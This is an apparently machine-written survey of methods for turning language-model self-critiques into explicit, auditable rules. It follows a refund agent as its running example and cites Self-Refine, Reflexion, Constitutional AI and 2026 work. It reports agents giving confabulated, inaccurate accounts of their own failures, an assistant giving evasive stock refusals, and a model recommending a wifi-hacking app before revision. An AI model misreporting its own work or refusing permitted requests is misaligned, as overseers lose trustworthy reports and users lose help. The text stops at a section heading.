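# Turning a Language Model's Self-Critiques into Explicit, Auditable Rules

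## What a self-critique is and what a rule set adds

A self-critique, also called a reflection, is free text that a language model writes about what was wrong with its own output or actions and what to do instead. The critique is fluent and often helps the model do better on a second try, but it is sometimes wrong about what the mistake was. Researchers first used self-critiques mostly to improve that second try. Later work has tried to turn them into lasting written rules that people can read, check and change.

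Many of these models now work as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. An agent of this kind has two parts, the model and the ordinary code around it, called the harness. The model writes the next step as text. The harness carries out that step, for instance by calling a payment tool, then adds the result to the model's prompt and asks for the next step. The trace is the record of one attempt at a task, with its steps, tool calls and observations. An agent's self-critique is a claim about a trace, so someone can check it.

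### How a model comes to criticize its own work

The basic recipe dates from March 2023, when *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model to write a draft, give feedback on it, and then revise the draft using that feedback. The process repeats for at most four rounds, and all earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt. Examples in the prompt steer the model toward feedback that is "actionable", meaning it proposes a concrete change, and "specific", meaning it refers to particular phrases in the output. For a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback is to replace the loop with the formula N(N+1)/2.

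The benefit of specific feedback depends on the task. In reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. In speeding up code, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Over seven tasks, the whole procedure raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but in mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points because the models could not find their own errors. On 94% of the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above 5 points.

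*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, applies the idea to an agent's whole attempt at a task. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model reads the trace and the score and writes a short first-person note, which goes into the Actor's prompt for the next attempt. The Evaluator can be crude. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, one version called for a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. With the notes, the agent finished 130 of 134 chores within 12 rounds of attempts, while the same agent without them stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round.

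These results come from models that are now several generations old, so the sizes of the gains are mainly of historical interest, but two of the comparisons still help show how useful a critique is. On questions that required reasoning over Wikipedia text, the agent scored 8 points higher with a written reflection than with a plain copy of its last attempt, so the explanation added something that the raw record did not. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with reflections and unit tests to run, and 52% with reflections but no tests. Without test results, the agent could not tell whether its code was already correct, and it broke working programs by editing them.

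### Why the notes rarely outlive the task

One AlfWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In its first attempt, the agent found both objects on desk 1, picked up the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp from there, which had no effect. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

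Shinn and colleagues present this as a lesson about the right order. The second trace fits that reading poorly, since the agent again took the mug before it touched the lamp. What probably helped was the location. But "the lamp is on desk 1" is true in one room of one game, and it is worthless to an agent in any other room. The part of the note that sounds general, lamp before mug, is the doubtful part. (Reflections that name a false cause are common enough to need a check of their own.)

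The way the notes are stored also makes them short-lived. Shinn and colleagues capped the memory at one to three reflections so that the prompt would fit the models of the time. Newer models can take longer prompts, but the small cap remains in use. The household agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps at most three notes and drops the oldest when it adds a fourth. That is often enough for retrying the same task, but an agent that meets a similar problem a month later has no earlier notes to use.

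An agent that keeps accumulating experience without merging or pruning it can lose its early gains and end up performing worse than an agent with no memory, as experiments in *Hippo* (2026) show. The paper describes a memory system that separates reflections on single attempts from a lasting memory that draws on many tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares ten set-ups for agents that learn from their own runs, including three that range from storing notes to extracting rules. The simplest stores a summary of each episode, another extracts rules from individual episodes, and the most cautious activates an extracted rule only after several episodes have supported it.

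### The reverse direction: principles first

In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the model chooses what to criticize. In Constitutional AI, which is slightly older, people write the principles, and the model criticizes its answers against them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, which they acknowledge choosing in an ad hoc way. They started from a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hacking.

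Bai and colleagues generated four such rounds of critique and revision for each of roughly 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round, and trained a model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers under one of the principles, and those comparisons supplied the reward signal for further training. Human raters judged the resulting assistant less harmful than its predecessors, though its training used no human labels for harm.

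Bai and colleagues read through samples from their largest model and found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally an improvement, and for large models, skipping the critique and asking for the revision directly made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness score. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn critiques into rules, because a better revision is poor evidence that the model's stated reason for the change was correct.

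This scheme does not require training. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the principles in the prompt and has the model rate its own answer from 1 to 5 on each one. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and revises the answer before the user sees it. Other methods work in reverse, deriving a constitution from a model's corrections.

Published constitutions have grown long. The one Anthropic issued for its Claude models in January 2026 runs to 84 pages, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. In October, OpenAI reorganized its counterpart, the Model Spec, around five values and admitted that its models do not yet fully follow it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert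 and colleagues, 2026) points out that more developers are now publishing such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

### A refund agent, and the words for what it needs

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle returns. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund and write to the customer. The shop flags a refund as a mistake, and the harness prompts the model to explain what went wrong. The critique reads: "I refunded the order without checking the purchase date. I should have confirmed it was within 30 days."

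By the standards of Self-Refine this is good feedback, specific and actionable. As a note for a retry it is useless, because there will be no retry: the money has left. Whatever value the critique has lies in orders that the agent has not seen yet, and for those somebody has to write something like this:

> When a customer asks for a refund, check the purchase date. Issue the refund only if the purchase was at most 30 days ago.

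That is a *rule*, a stored statement of a condition and what to do when it holds. The model's two sentences critiqued one past order, and they do not by themselves justify a rule that covers every future order. The *rule set* is all the rules in force, together with any priorities and exceptions among them.

A *constitution*, in the original sense, is a short list of general principles in plain language that guides or trains a model. One of the principles in Constitutional AI asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The shop could adopt that sentence tomorrow, and it would not tell the agent what to do on day 31. At the other extreme stands the *symbolic rule*, whose parts come from a fixed vocabulary or from code, so that a program can compare it with other rules or run it:

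`if action == "refund" and days_since_purchase > 30: block`

The program does not need to understand what a refund is. It does need someone to have defined `days_since_purchase`.

Much of what governs a model's behavior has none of these forms. An *implicit learned norm* is a regularity that nobody has written down but that training has put into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An earlier Anthropic assistant used to answer sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues traced this habit to the crowdworkers who had rated its answers and rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Training on written principles can have such side effects too. When Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional model for too long, its replies to most hostile prompts began to include "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

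The case for writing rules down rests largely on two properties. One is *auditability*, or how well an outsider can find which rule bore on a decision, where it came from and whether the agent followed it. If a customer complains about a refusal on day 40, the shop's manager can open the rule set, find the 30-day rule and compare it with the trace. A model trained on human ratings offers nothing comparable. Such training typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues argue that even publishing them would reveal little about the training objective, since no one can summarize their combined effect. Reflections are at least readable, and Shinn and colleagues suggested that people could monitor them before an agent uses a tool. But reading them does not show which of them, if any, decided a case. A written rule also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

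*Editability* is how easily one can change a single norm without changing other behavior. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days over Christmas, someone replaces one number in the rule. Constitutional AI is moderately editable. Bai and colleagues could make their model less preachy by rewording principles, without new human labels, but the new wording takes effect only through another round of training, which may also shift other behavior.

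### What the first rule leaves open

The refund rule looks finished. A new employee who received it as an instruction would soon come back with questions:

- Did the agent really skip the date, or does the critique only claim so?
- Where does the figure of 30 days come from? It may be the shop's policy, or it may be the model's idea of what shops usually do.
- Do the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery?
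- What happens on day 31: a refusal, store credit, a message to a human colleague?
- Does the limit apply to a kettle that arrived broken? If another rule promises an immediate refund for damaged goods, which of the two wins?
- Is it enough for the agent to read the rule, or should a program stop the payment?
- Would the agent act differently if the rule said "verify" where it now says "check"?
- When someone wants to delete the rule next year, how will they find out why it exists?

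Some of these are for the shop to decide, and no amount of further reflection by the model will settle them. The others call for work on the critique, the rule and the rules around it, in roughly this order:

1. Check the critique against the trace.
2. Write the rule, and choose a form that suits the way the shop will enforce it.
3. Consolidate it with other candidate rules, so that ten refund mistakes do not leave ten near-copies.
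4. Record which critique, trace and model it came from.
5. Reconcile it with the rules that contradict it.
6. Test it on cases near its edges and in different wordings.
7. Audit what the agent does against what the rule set says, and edit whichever is wrong.

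## Checking a self-critique before writing a rule from it

The refund agent's critique was that it had refunded an order without checking the purchase date. Before turning that into a rule, the shop's manager opens the trace:

1. The customer asks for a refund on order 4471, a pair of headphones.
2. The agent requests the customer's recent orders and gets two, 4471 and 4502.
3. The agent opens order 4502 and reads its purchase date, which was 12 days ago.
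4. The agent refunds order 4471, which the customer bought 53 days ago.

So the agent did check a purchase date, but for a different order. The obvious rule, to check the date and refund only within 30 days, would not have prevented this refund, because the agent already appeared to follow it in step 3. It would also do some harm, since the manager would think the problem was solved. A rule that fits the trace would require the order number in the date lookup to match the one in the refund.

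### Why a model invents a cause

The model's only feedback from the harness was that the refund was a mistake. That feedback fits many errors, such as a purchase too old to refund, a wrong amount or an item the shop never takes back. The prompt still requires an explanation, so the model writes a likely one, such as that nobody checked the date.

A confabulated reflection is a self-critique that gives a cause the trace does not support. The term comes from psychology, where confabulation means mistaking something one's own mind produced for something one observed. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, attribute the problem to coarse feedback. A pass/fail signal does not show which step went wrong, while a failed unit test at least shows which input broke the program.

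A rule goes into the prompt for every later task that meets its condition, so one invented cause can affect thousands of orders, whereas a false note in Reflexion affects only retries of the same task. A false rule can also be hard to correct. Dixit and colleagues point to the risk that an agent which wrongly concludes that an approach always fails will never try it again, and so will never produce the trace that would refute the rule.

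### False notes in the Reflexion logs

Dixit and colleagues measured confabulation in the public logs of Reflexion, in which GPT-3.5-turbo attempted 134 AlfWorld household tasks up to 15 times each. They count a note as confabulated if it doesn't mention the object the task is about. This test is easy to compute but crude, because a note that names the right mug but gives the wrong step as the cause of the failure still passes. The doubtful "lamp before mug" lesson from the previous section would also pass.

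They also measure how far the notes on a task repeat themselves:

repetition rate = (notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier note) / (all notes − 1)

A near copy is a note whose text similarity to an earlier note is at least 0.85. If the rate of near copies for a task is 0.5 or more, the agent's memory of that task is called frozen.

Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, 16 had frozen memory. None of the 121 notes on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the game restated the real task at the start of every attempt. The frozen tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for tasks whose notes kept changing.

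Hard tasks might produce repetitive notes, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts with notes now succeeded on the first attempt. The other 14 still failed within ten attempts. The direct evidence that false notes do harm therefore comes from two tasks.

Logs from other kinds of task are loosely consistent with the idea that coarse feedback is to blame. Memory froze on 55 of 67 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store with pass/fail feedback, and on only 4 of 23 programming problems with unit tests. However, shopping and programming differ in much more than their feedback. The typical fault in WebShop was also milder than an invented task. Of 218 notes on frozen tasks, 121 described the symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement of size, color or price the item failed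 to meet.

The remedy uses a small program, instead of the model, to find the failures. It searches the trace for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for identical actions in a row. The harness puts these into the prompt, and the model has to explain those failures and no others. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, partly because the new prompt also restates the task and asks for exact object names. The average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. However, better notes did not make up for the models' limited abilities. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 when it had no memory. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes without the remedy and also solved only 2.

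The figure of 0 out of 121 needs some caution because the data look inconsistent. Dixit and colleagues count the original agent as having solved none of the 16 tasks, yet they list each as taking between 2 and 14 attempts to solve. These figures add up to 121, the number of notes, so they may be counts of notes instead. But a task with only two notes in a run of up to 15 attempts was presumably solved on the third. If so, the agent completed household tasks while its notes were about the wrong objects, which suggests a mismatch between task labels and logs.

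The step from notes to rules is also untested. ExpeL, a system from 2024, turns an agent's experience into one set of rules for all tasks. Dixit and colleagues argue that an invented cause would do more damage there, because a false rule with two votes in its favor becomes hard to remove and applies to every task. This is plausible, but they studied only Reflexion and leave ExpeL to future work.

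### How well models find their own mistakes

In 2023, language models were bad at critiquing their own answers to reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on grade-school mathematics had dropped from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier work, including Reflexion, had reported gains on such tasks because it used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models had trouble finding a mistake but could often repair it once told where it was.

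That general conclusion is now out of date. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that a second look helps most when the model can check its answer against explicit constraints. In logic puzzles that ask for true/false values satisfying a formula, a second look removed about 66% of the errors and made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, it made up to 13% wrong.

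The results for open-weight models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 of them. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no questions about a text, for 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and for 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang breaks the net effect into two parts:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

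Here *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model starts at 95% accuracy and revision makes 2% of its right answers wrong. This lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, so revision must correct 38% of the wrong answers to bring it back to 95%. A good model therefore has little to gain from revising its answers at random. Its remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one.

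*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) summarizes research showing that successful self-correction usually involves an outside signal, such as a tool's output. The summary also describes a "blind spot" in which models handle their own errors differently from errors that come from elsewhere.

An agent's trace contains many outside signals, but the step that caused a failure can still be hard to find. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the full traces of failed tasks and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, picked the right step in 43% to 52% of short traces (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). The percentages imply that there were only 28 long traces, so differences between the models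 mean little. The models were judging other agents' work, so the blind spot for one's own errors does not explain the low scores.

A written critique may leave out information that the model's activations encode. For Qwen 7B, a small open model, the best prompt found the failing step in 14% of short traces, while a simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the model's activations found it in 48%. A more structured search through the trace also helps, though accuracy remains low. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps. It found the decisive step in 29.1% of the harder traces, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method.

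How well a self-critique is written does not show how accurate its diagnosis is. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers to their writers' ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, which sounds insightful, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when it saw the answers without any background. This is a small case study with only three texts, but it gives a reason not to accept a critique just because it sounds self-aware.

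### Comparing with a trace that went right

The most direct check is to compare the failed trace with a correct one for the same task. RIMRULE, a method for extracting if-then rules from failures, uses correct traces in this way. In the refund agent's failed trace, the date lookup and the payment have different order numbers, whereas in a correct refund they have the same one.

This comparison requires a correct trace. Benchmarks often include one, but a business usually has to write it or find a similar case that went well. There may also be several correct routes, so a difference is not necessarily an error. For example, an agent can read the date before or after greeting the customer.

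Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, do not need a matching trace. They train a small model on successful traces, then use it to score each step of a failed trace by how far it departs from the usual pattern. This suits a shop with thousands of successful refund traces on file. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such a model is limited because it has learned only from successes. Earlier methods that trained on failures relied on labels for the faulty step in each trace, which are expensive and often ambiguous.

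### Refusing to store an unsupported lesson

A cheaper safeguard is to let the model decline. DiscernMem, the system that Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, has a model choose between "STORE" and "NO_MEMORY" before it drafts any rule. The prompt allows storage only if all of these hold:

- The agent made an identifiable decision, check or revision.
- Something observed in the trace links that choice to progress, or to preventing an error for which there is evidence.
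- The rule would still be useful without the names, values and wording of the original case.

A bare score or an unexplained failure does not qualify. The refund critique fails the second condition because nothing in the trace supports the claim that the agent skipped the date. "The lamp is on desk 1" fails the third condition.

The filter is strict enough to reject good lessons too. Its prompt forbids the model from inferring a solution that isn't in the trace, and a failed trace qualifies only if the agent made a supported correction or a similar good decision in it. The refund agent never noticed that its order numbers didn't match, so the prompt, if followed literally, would reject the correct lesson along with the false one. The filter is also just another language model's judgment, in this case a small model with four billion parameters.

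Flawed rules still get through. One stored rule allowed an agent to drop a ball only when it was carrying the ball and the target location was "reachable and valid", but the agent could not observe whether a location met that condition. On a later task, it repeatedly picked up and dropped the same ball, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.50. DiscernMem found the flaw by rerunning the task with and without the rule, then deleted the unobservable condition.

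Hao and colleagues tested the whole system on factual questions, programming and planning in three frameworks for teams of agents. It had the highest average score in each framework, with gains of 11 to 17 points over agents without memory. But the scores for agents without memory came from another paper. When Hao and colleagues ran one framework themselves with no rules supplied, it scored 26.43 in planning and 80.75 in programming, compared with 16.39 and 68.40 in the other paper. Measured against their own runs, the system's gain in that framework falls from 12.8 points to about 2.7 in planning and from 13.2 to about 0.9 in programming. All scores come from single runs.

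They never switched off the storage decision alone, so its share of even this smaller gain is unknown. When they switched off the tests that a repaired rule has to pass before it replaces the old one, the planning score dropped to 26.31, about the same as with no rules. This was one run on 60 problems, but it suggests that unchecked edits can cancel any benefit from the memory.

Those tests take the most work. Each one reruns a task, so the task must be repeatable and a program must be able to score the result. The shop cannot send a customer's money twice for a test, so it would need a test copy of its order system.

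### Waiting for a second episode

One bad refund may be a fluke, so another option is to wait until the same lesson comes up again. Two of the memories in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* differ only in when they activate a rule. One does so after a single episode, and the other only after a second episode produces the same strategy under the same observable conditions. The agents traded in a simulated market and had five episodes to learn from. In the table, zero is the result of an agent that stores nothing, and higher is better.

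| Test | Rule after one episode | Rule after two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes of a familiar kind | −0.460 | −0.036 |
| Episodes with a changed display or other opponents | −0.166 | 0.062 |
| Improvement after the market's pattern reversed | 0.716 | −0.180 |
| Overall | −0.171 | −0.092 |

Waiting removed most of the harm on familiar episodes, but agents with either version of the memory still performed worse than the agent that stored nothing. The two versions used about the same number of tokens.

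The check delayed new rules. When the pattern reversed, the agent saw only two episodes of the new one, so a replacement rule could not take effect until the second was over. The faster memory gained 0.716, but it started from −0.628 just before the new evidence arrived, so it reached only 0.088. None of the differences in adapting to the reversal was statistically significant.

The experiment also included a stricter gate, for a different kind of memory, that accepts an update only if it passes tests on earlier cases. The gate halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%. It also missed a better update 16.5% of the time, whereas accepting updates freely missed none. Its tests predicted performance on new cases no better than before (56% agreement against 57%), so the gate was safer mainly because it accepted fewer updates.

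A threshold of two critiques is also weak when the same model writes both. In the Reflexion logs, the agent gave nearly the same wrong diagnosis in all nine of its notes on one programming problem. Those were retries of one task, not separate episodes, but a model that wrongly blames an unchecked date for one bad refund may well do the same for the next if it gets the same bare message. The threshold should therefore apply to the number of traces that support the lesson, not the number of critiques that agree.

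The shop also doesn't have to wait for a second loss, because the manager can search the old traces for refunds where the order number in the date lookup differs from the one in the payment. If the search finds others, the lesson about matching order numbers has its second episode. If it finds none, the lesson can stay pending, and a person can decide whether one lost payment is reason enough to adopt it anyway.

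## Choosing how rules are written and enforced

The lesson from order 4471 is that the agent must check the date of the order it is about to refund. Assuming for now that the 30-day limit is the shop's policy, the manager still has to decide how to write the rule. That choice affects who can check the rule and whether it can be enforced.

### One rule in three forms

The easiest version to write is a sentence or two:

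> Before refunding an order, look up that order's purchase date. Refund it only if the purchase was at most 30 days ago.

Everyone at the shop can read this and object to it, including the staff who know how returns work in practice. A program can do very little with it, so the shop needs a person or another language model to check whether it contradicts another sentence in the rule set. The wording also leaves gaps, such as what to do on day 31, and the agent will fill them itself, perhaps differently each time.

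The manager could instead fill in a record with fixed fields:

```
action:      refund
requires:    read_order
same_value:  order_id
limit:       days_since_purchase <= 30
otherwise:   ask_staff
```

Staff can read this after a short explanation. A program can check that every field has a permitted value and that no other record sets a different limit for refunds. To fill in the "otherwise" field, the manager must also decide what happens on day 31. The record omits anything that has no field, such as the reason for the limit or a request to be lenient with a customer who was in hospital.

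Fixed fields help a program only if their contents also come from a fixed vocabulary. *OmniReflect* (Bharadwaj, Verma and Ferreira, 2025) asked models to store each error as a "mistake" and a "solution". In one of GPT-4o's records, the mistake is that the agent went to places that don't exist, and the solution is to check the available places carefully. Both fields contain ordinary prose, so a program can compare two records no better than it can compare any two sentences. Gemini 2.0 and the small model Qwen3-4B also broke the requested format in more than half of cases, though newer models are probably better at this. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stores each rule both as a sentence and in a structured symbolic form.

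The last option is code:

```
def may_refund(order_id, today):
    order = orders[order_id]
    return (today - order.purchase_date).days <= 30
```

This function takes the date from the order the agent wants to refund, so it cannot confuse orders 4471 and 4502. The clause about matching order numbers is no longer needed. The manager can run the function on last year's refunds and list every one it would have blocked. But fewer people at the shop can read it, and it checks only the date, so a photo of a broken kettle would not change the result.

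(Some systems store rules in a graph, but each node still needs a rule in one of these forms.)

How a rule is written limits how the shop can enforce it. A rule written as a sentence can go into the agent's prompt, but the model may not follow it. If there are many such sentences, a language model can judge each one separately and a statistical formula can combine the judgments. A rule written as code can be a hard check that stops the payment whatever the model proposes.

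### Putting the text in the prompt

Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, gives an agent a folder of text files and the tools to list, read, write and edit them. The agent works through writing tasks in this way:

1. It writes a text, such as a film review.
2. A separate model, the evaluator, scores the text against a rubric that the agent cannot see, and writes a critique.
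3. The agent turns the critique into general guidelines and saves them in a new file or adds them to an old one.
4. Before the next task, it looks at the file names, opens the files that seem relevant and writes with their contents in its prompt.

In one example of step 3, the critique is that paragraph 2 lacks synesthetic language (descriptions that mix the senses). The agent saves a principle to prefer "colors that sound, sounds that taste" in all such texts.

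Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on series of three related tasks. After two rounds of feedback, the agents with files scored at least as well as the same models criticizing and rewriting every text against the rubric, a method that costs much more per task. In a longer run of 12 mixed tasks, Sonnet 4.5 built up eight files and scored 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.52 without files or feedback.

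Much of this gain probably comes from learning the evaluator's criteria. One rubric counts perfectly grammatical language as a failure, which no model would guess. The agent's file for that kind of task lists "lexical anarchy" with a weight of 15%, exactly as the hidden rubric does, so the agent had more or less copied the rubric from the critiques. The evaluator that wrote those critiques also gave the scores. Learning criteria this way is still useful to a shop, whose return policy a model also cannot guess, but it does not test rules that a model derives from its own account of a failure.

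The files are easy to inspect, and a person can correct them by hand. A reader would quickly spot, for example, that one file on duty-based ethics contains the advice that pressing charges may be a moral duty, which looks like a leftover from a single dilemma. The trace shows which files the agent opened, but it is harder to establish whether the agent followed them.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Policy Reflexion*, come closer to the refund agent's situation because their rules come from the agent's own failures. After a failed AlfWorld task, the model reads the trace and writes corrective rules in a structured, "predicate-like" form. The memory then grows according to this update rule:

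M ← M ∪ f(τ)

Here M is the set of stored rules, τ is the failed trace, and f(τ) is the set of new rules the model derives from it. The union (∪) adds the new rules to the old ones, but nothing in the formula removes false rules or merges similar ones. At each step of a later task, the harness selects the rules that seem relevant to the current state and puts them in the prompt.

With this memory, the model Qwen3-32B solved all 60 training tasks by the third round, while Reflexion reached 88.3% after five rounds. Wu and colleagues then froze the memory and ran the agent once on 74 new tasks. It solved 87.8% of them, compared with 86.9% for Reflexion. The difference is about 0.7 of a task, so the two methods are tied in accuracy.

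The tie counts in favor of the stored rules, since Reflexion had six rounds of practice on the test tasks and the agent with rules had a single attempt. But Wu and colleagues don't report a single attempt without rules on those 74 tasks, so it is unclear how much of the 87.8% is due to the rules.

### When a rule has exceptions to its exceptions

Models are better at following one rule than at combining several. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Rule Knowledge-Driven Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports that five models could reliably recall rules and apply them one at a time, but their scores on problems with several interacting rules leveled off at 5.4 out of 10.

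Return policies have this structure. A shop might refuse refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty, but refuse them again if the customer caused the fault. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested such nested exceptions with an invented law about spacecraft crews. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. As code, the whole provision fits on a few lines:

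```
ready = (hours >= 500 and licence) \
        or (age >= 60 and not orbital) \
        or hours >= 1000
```

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided 61 of 68 cases from the text of the law and the applicants' details. In the other seven, it rejected people who qualified. One of them was 59 and had 1,000 hours but no licence. The model seems to have treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven cases ten times, and the model was wrong every time, so a majority vote would not have helped.

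They then tried to fix the prompt by telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. They tried only one wording, and another might have worked better. Still, the result shows that an accurate instruction about one error can cause others, which is a reason to rerun all the old cases after any change to a prompt.

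By April, a month later, most of the original errors had disappeared. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same prompt and model name, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 had been right on all 68 from the start. On 20 harder cases about construction insurance, GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort made no mistakes, and three other set-ups made one or two each. Stronger models have come out since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how well today's best models handle nested exceptions. The change between March and April is a more lasting problem, because a team that tests its prompt on one date may later be running a different model under the same name.

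Simpson and colleagues work on a commercial alternative from Aethis, in which a language model translates a law into formal rules and a logic solver applies them. The solver matched the expected answer in all 225 cases of the main benchmark, but those answers came from the same formal rules that the solver was running, so a perfect score was guaranteed. The score shows that the solver executes rules consistently. It doesn't show that the rules translate the law correctly, as the paper acknowledges.

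A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal problems. A model extracted the facts and the solver then applied the rule, and this combination was right in 94.8% of cases. Whether evidence counts as hearsay depends on several conditions at once, and on that task the combination got 45 of 47 cases right, compared with 35 to 40 for three models working alone. On six randomly chosen tasks, most of them classifying a single clause, its lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. Formal rules seem to help most when many conditions interact. With a single condition, nearly all the difficulty is in extracting the facts correctly, which is the model's task with or without the solver.

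### Letting a formula weigh the rules

Some decisions depend on many weak clues, and no single rule settles them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RLIE*, studied tasks of this kind, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting which of two tweets will get more retweets. A language model proposes rules in plain English from labeled examples. It then judges each rule separately on each text, giving +1 if the rule favors "yes", −1 if it favors "no" and 0 if the rule does not apply. A logistic model, a standard statistical formula, turns these votes into a probability:

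p = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each z is a rule's vote, each β is that rule's weight, and b is a constant. The weights come from fitting the formula to the labeled examples, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. The 20 examples with the largest errors then go back to the language model, which revises its rules or adds new ones. The set never has more than ten rules.

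In the retweet task, a rule favoring a personal, authentic voice got a weight of 0.223, and a rule favoring clarity got 0.178. If b is zero, the voice rule favors the second tweet, and the clarity rule favors the first, the sum is 0.223 − 0.178 = 0.045, which gives the second tweet a 51% chance of winning. Anyone can retrace this calculation and see which rule decided the prediction, although the votes are still a language model's judgments.

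Yang and colleagues also gave the finished rules back to the language model and let it decide directly. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged over six tasks.

| Who makes the final decision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The formula | 73.5 |
| The model, given the rules | 70.8 |
| The model, given the rules and their weights | 68.6 |
| The model, given the rules, the weights and the formula's answer | 71.7 |

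The model did worse with the weights than without them. On average, it was less accurate than the formula even when the prompt included the formula's answer. Across three models and six tasks, the formula beat the prompt with the rules alone in 16 of 18 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. None of the prompts included the separate votes, so some of the formula's advantage may come from judging the rules one at a time.

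A scoring formula would be a bad way to enforce the 30-day limit. Points for and against can cancel out, so a polite customer with a long purchase history might collect enough points to outweigh a purchase date 53 days ago. A scoring formula would suit a question like whether a damage claim looks fraudulent, where the shop has several hundred old cases with known outcomes and no single clue is decisive.

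### Writing rules as code and testing them

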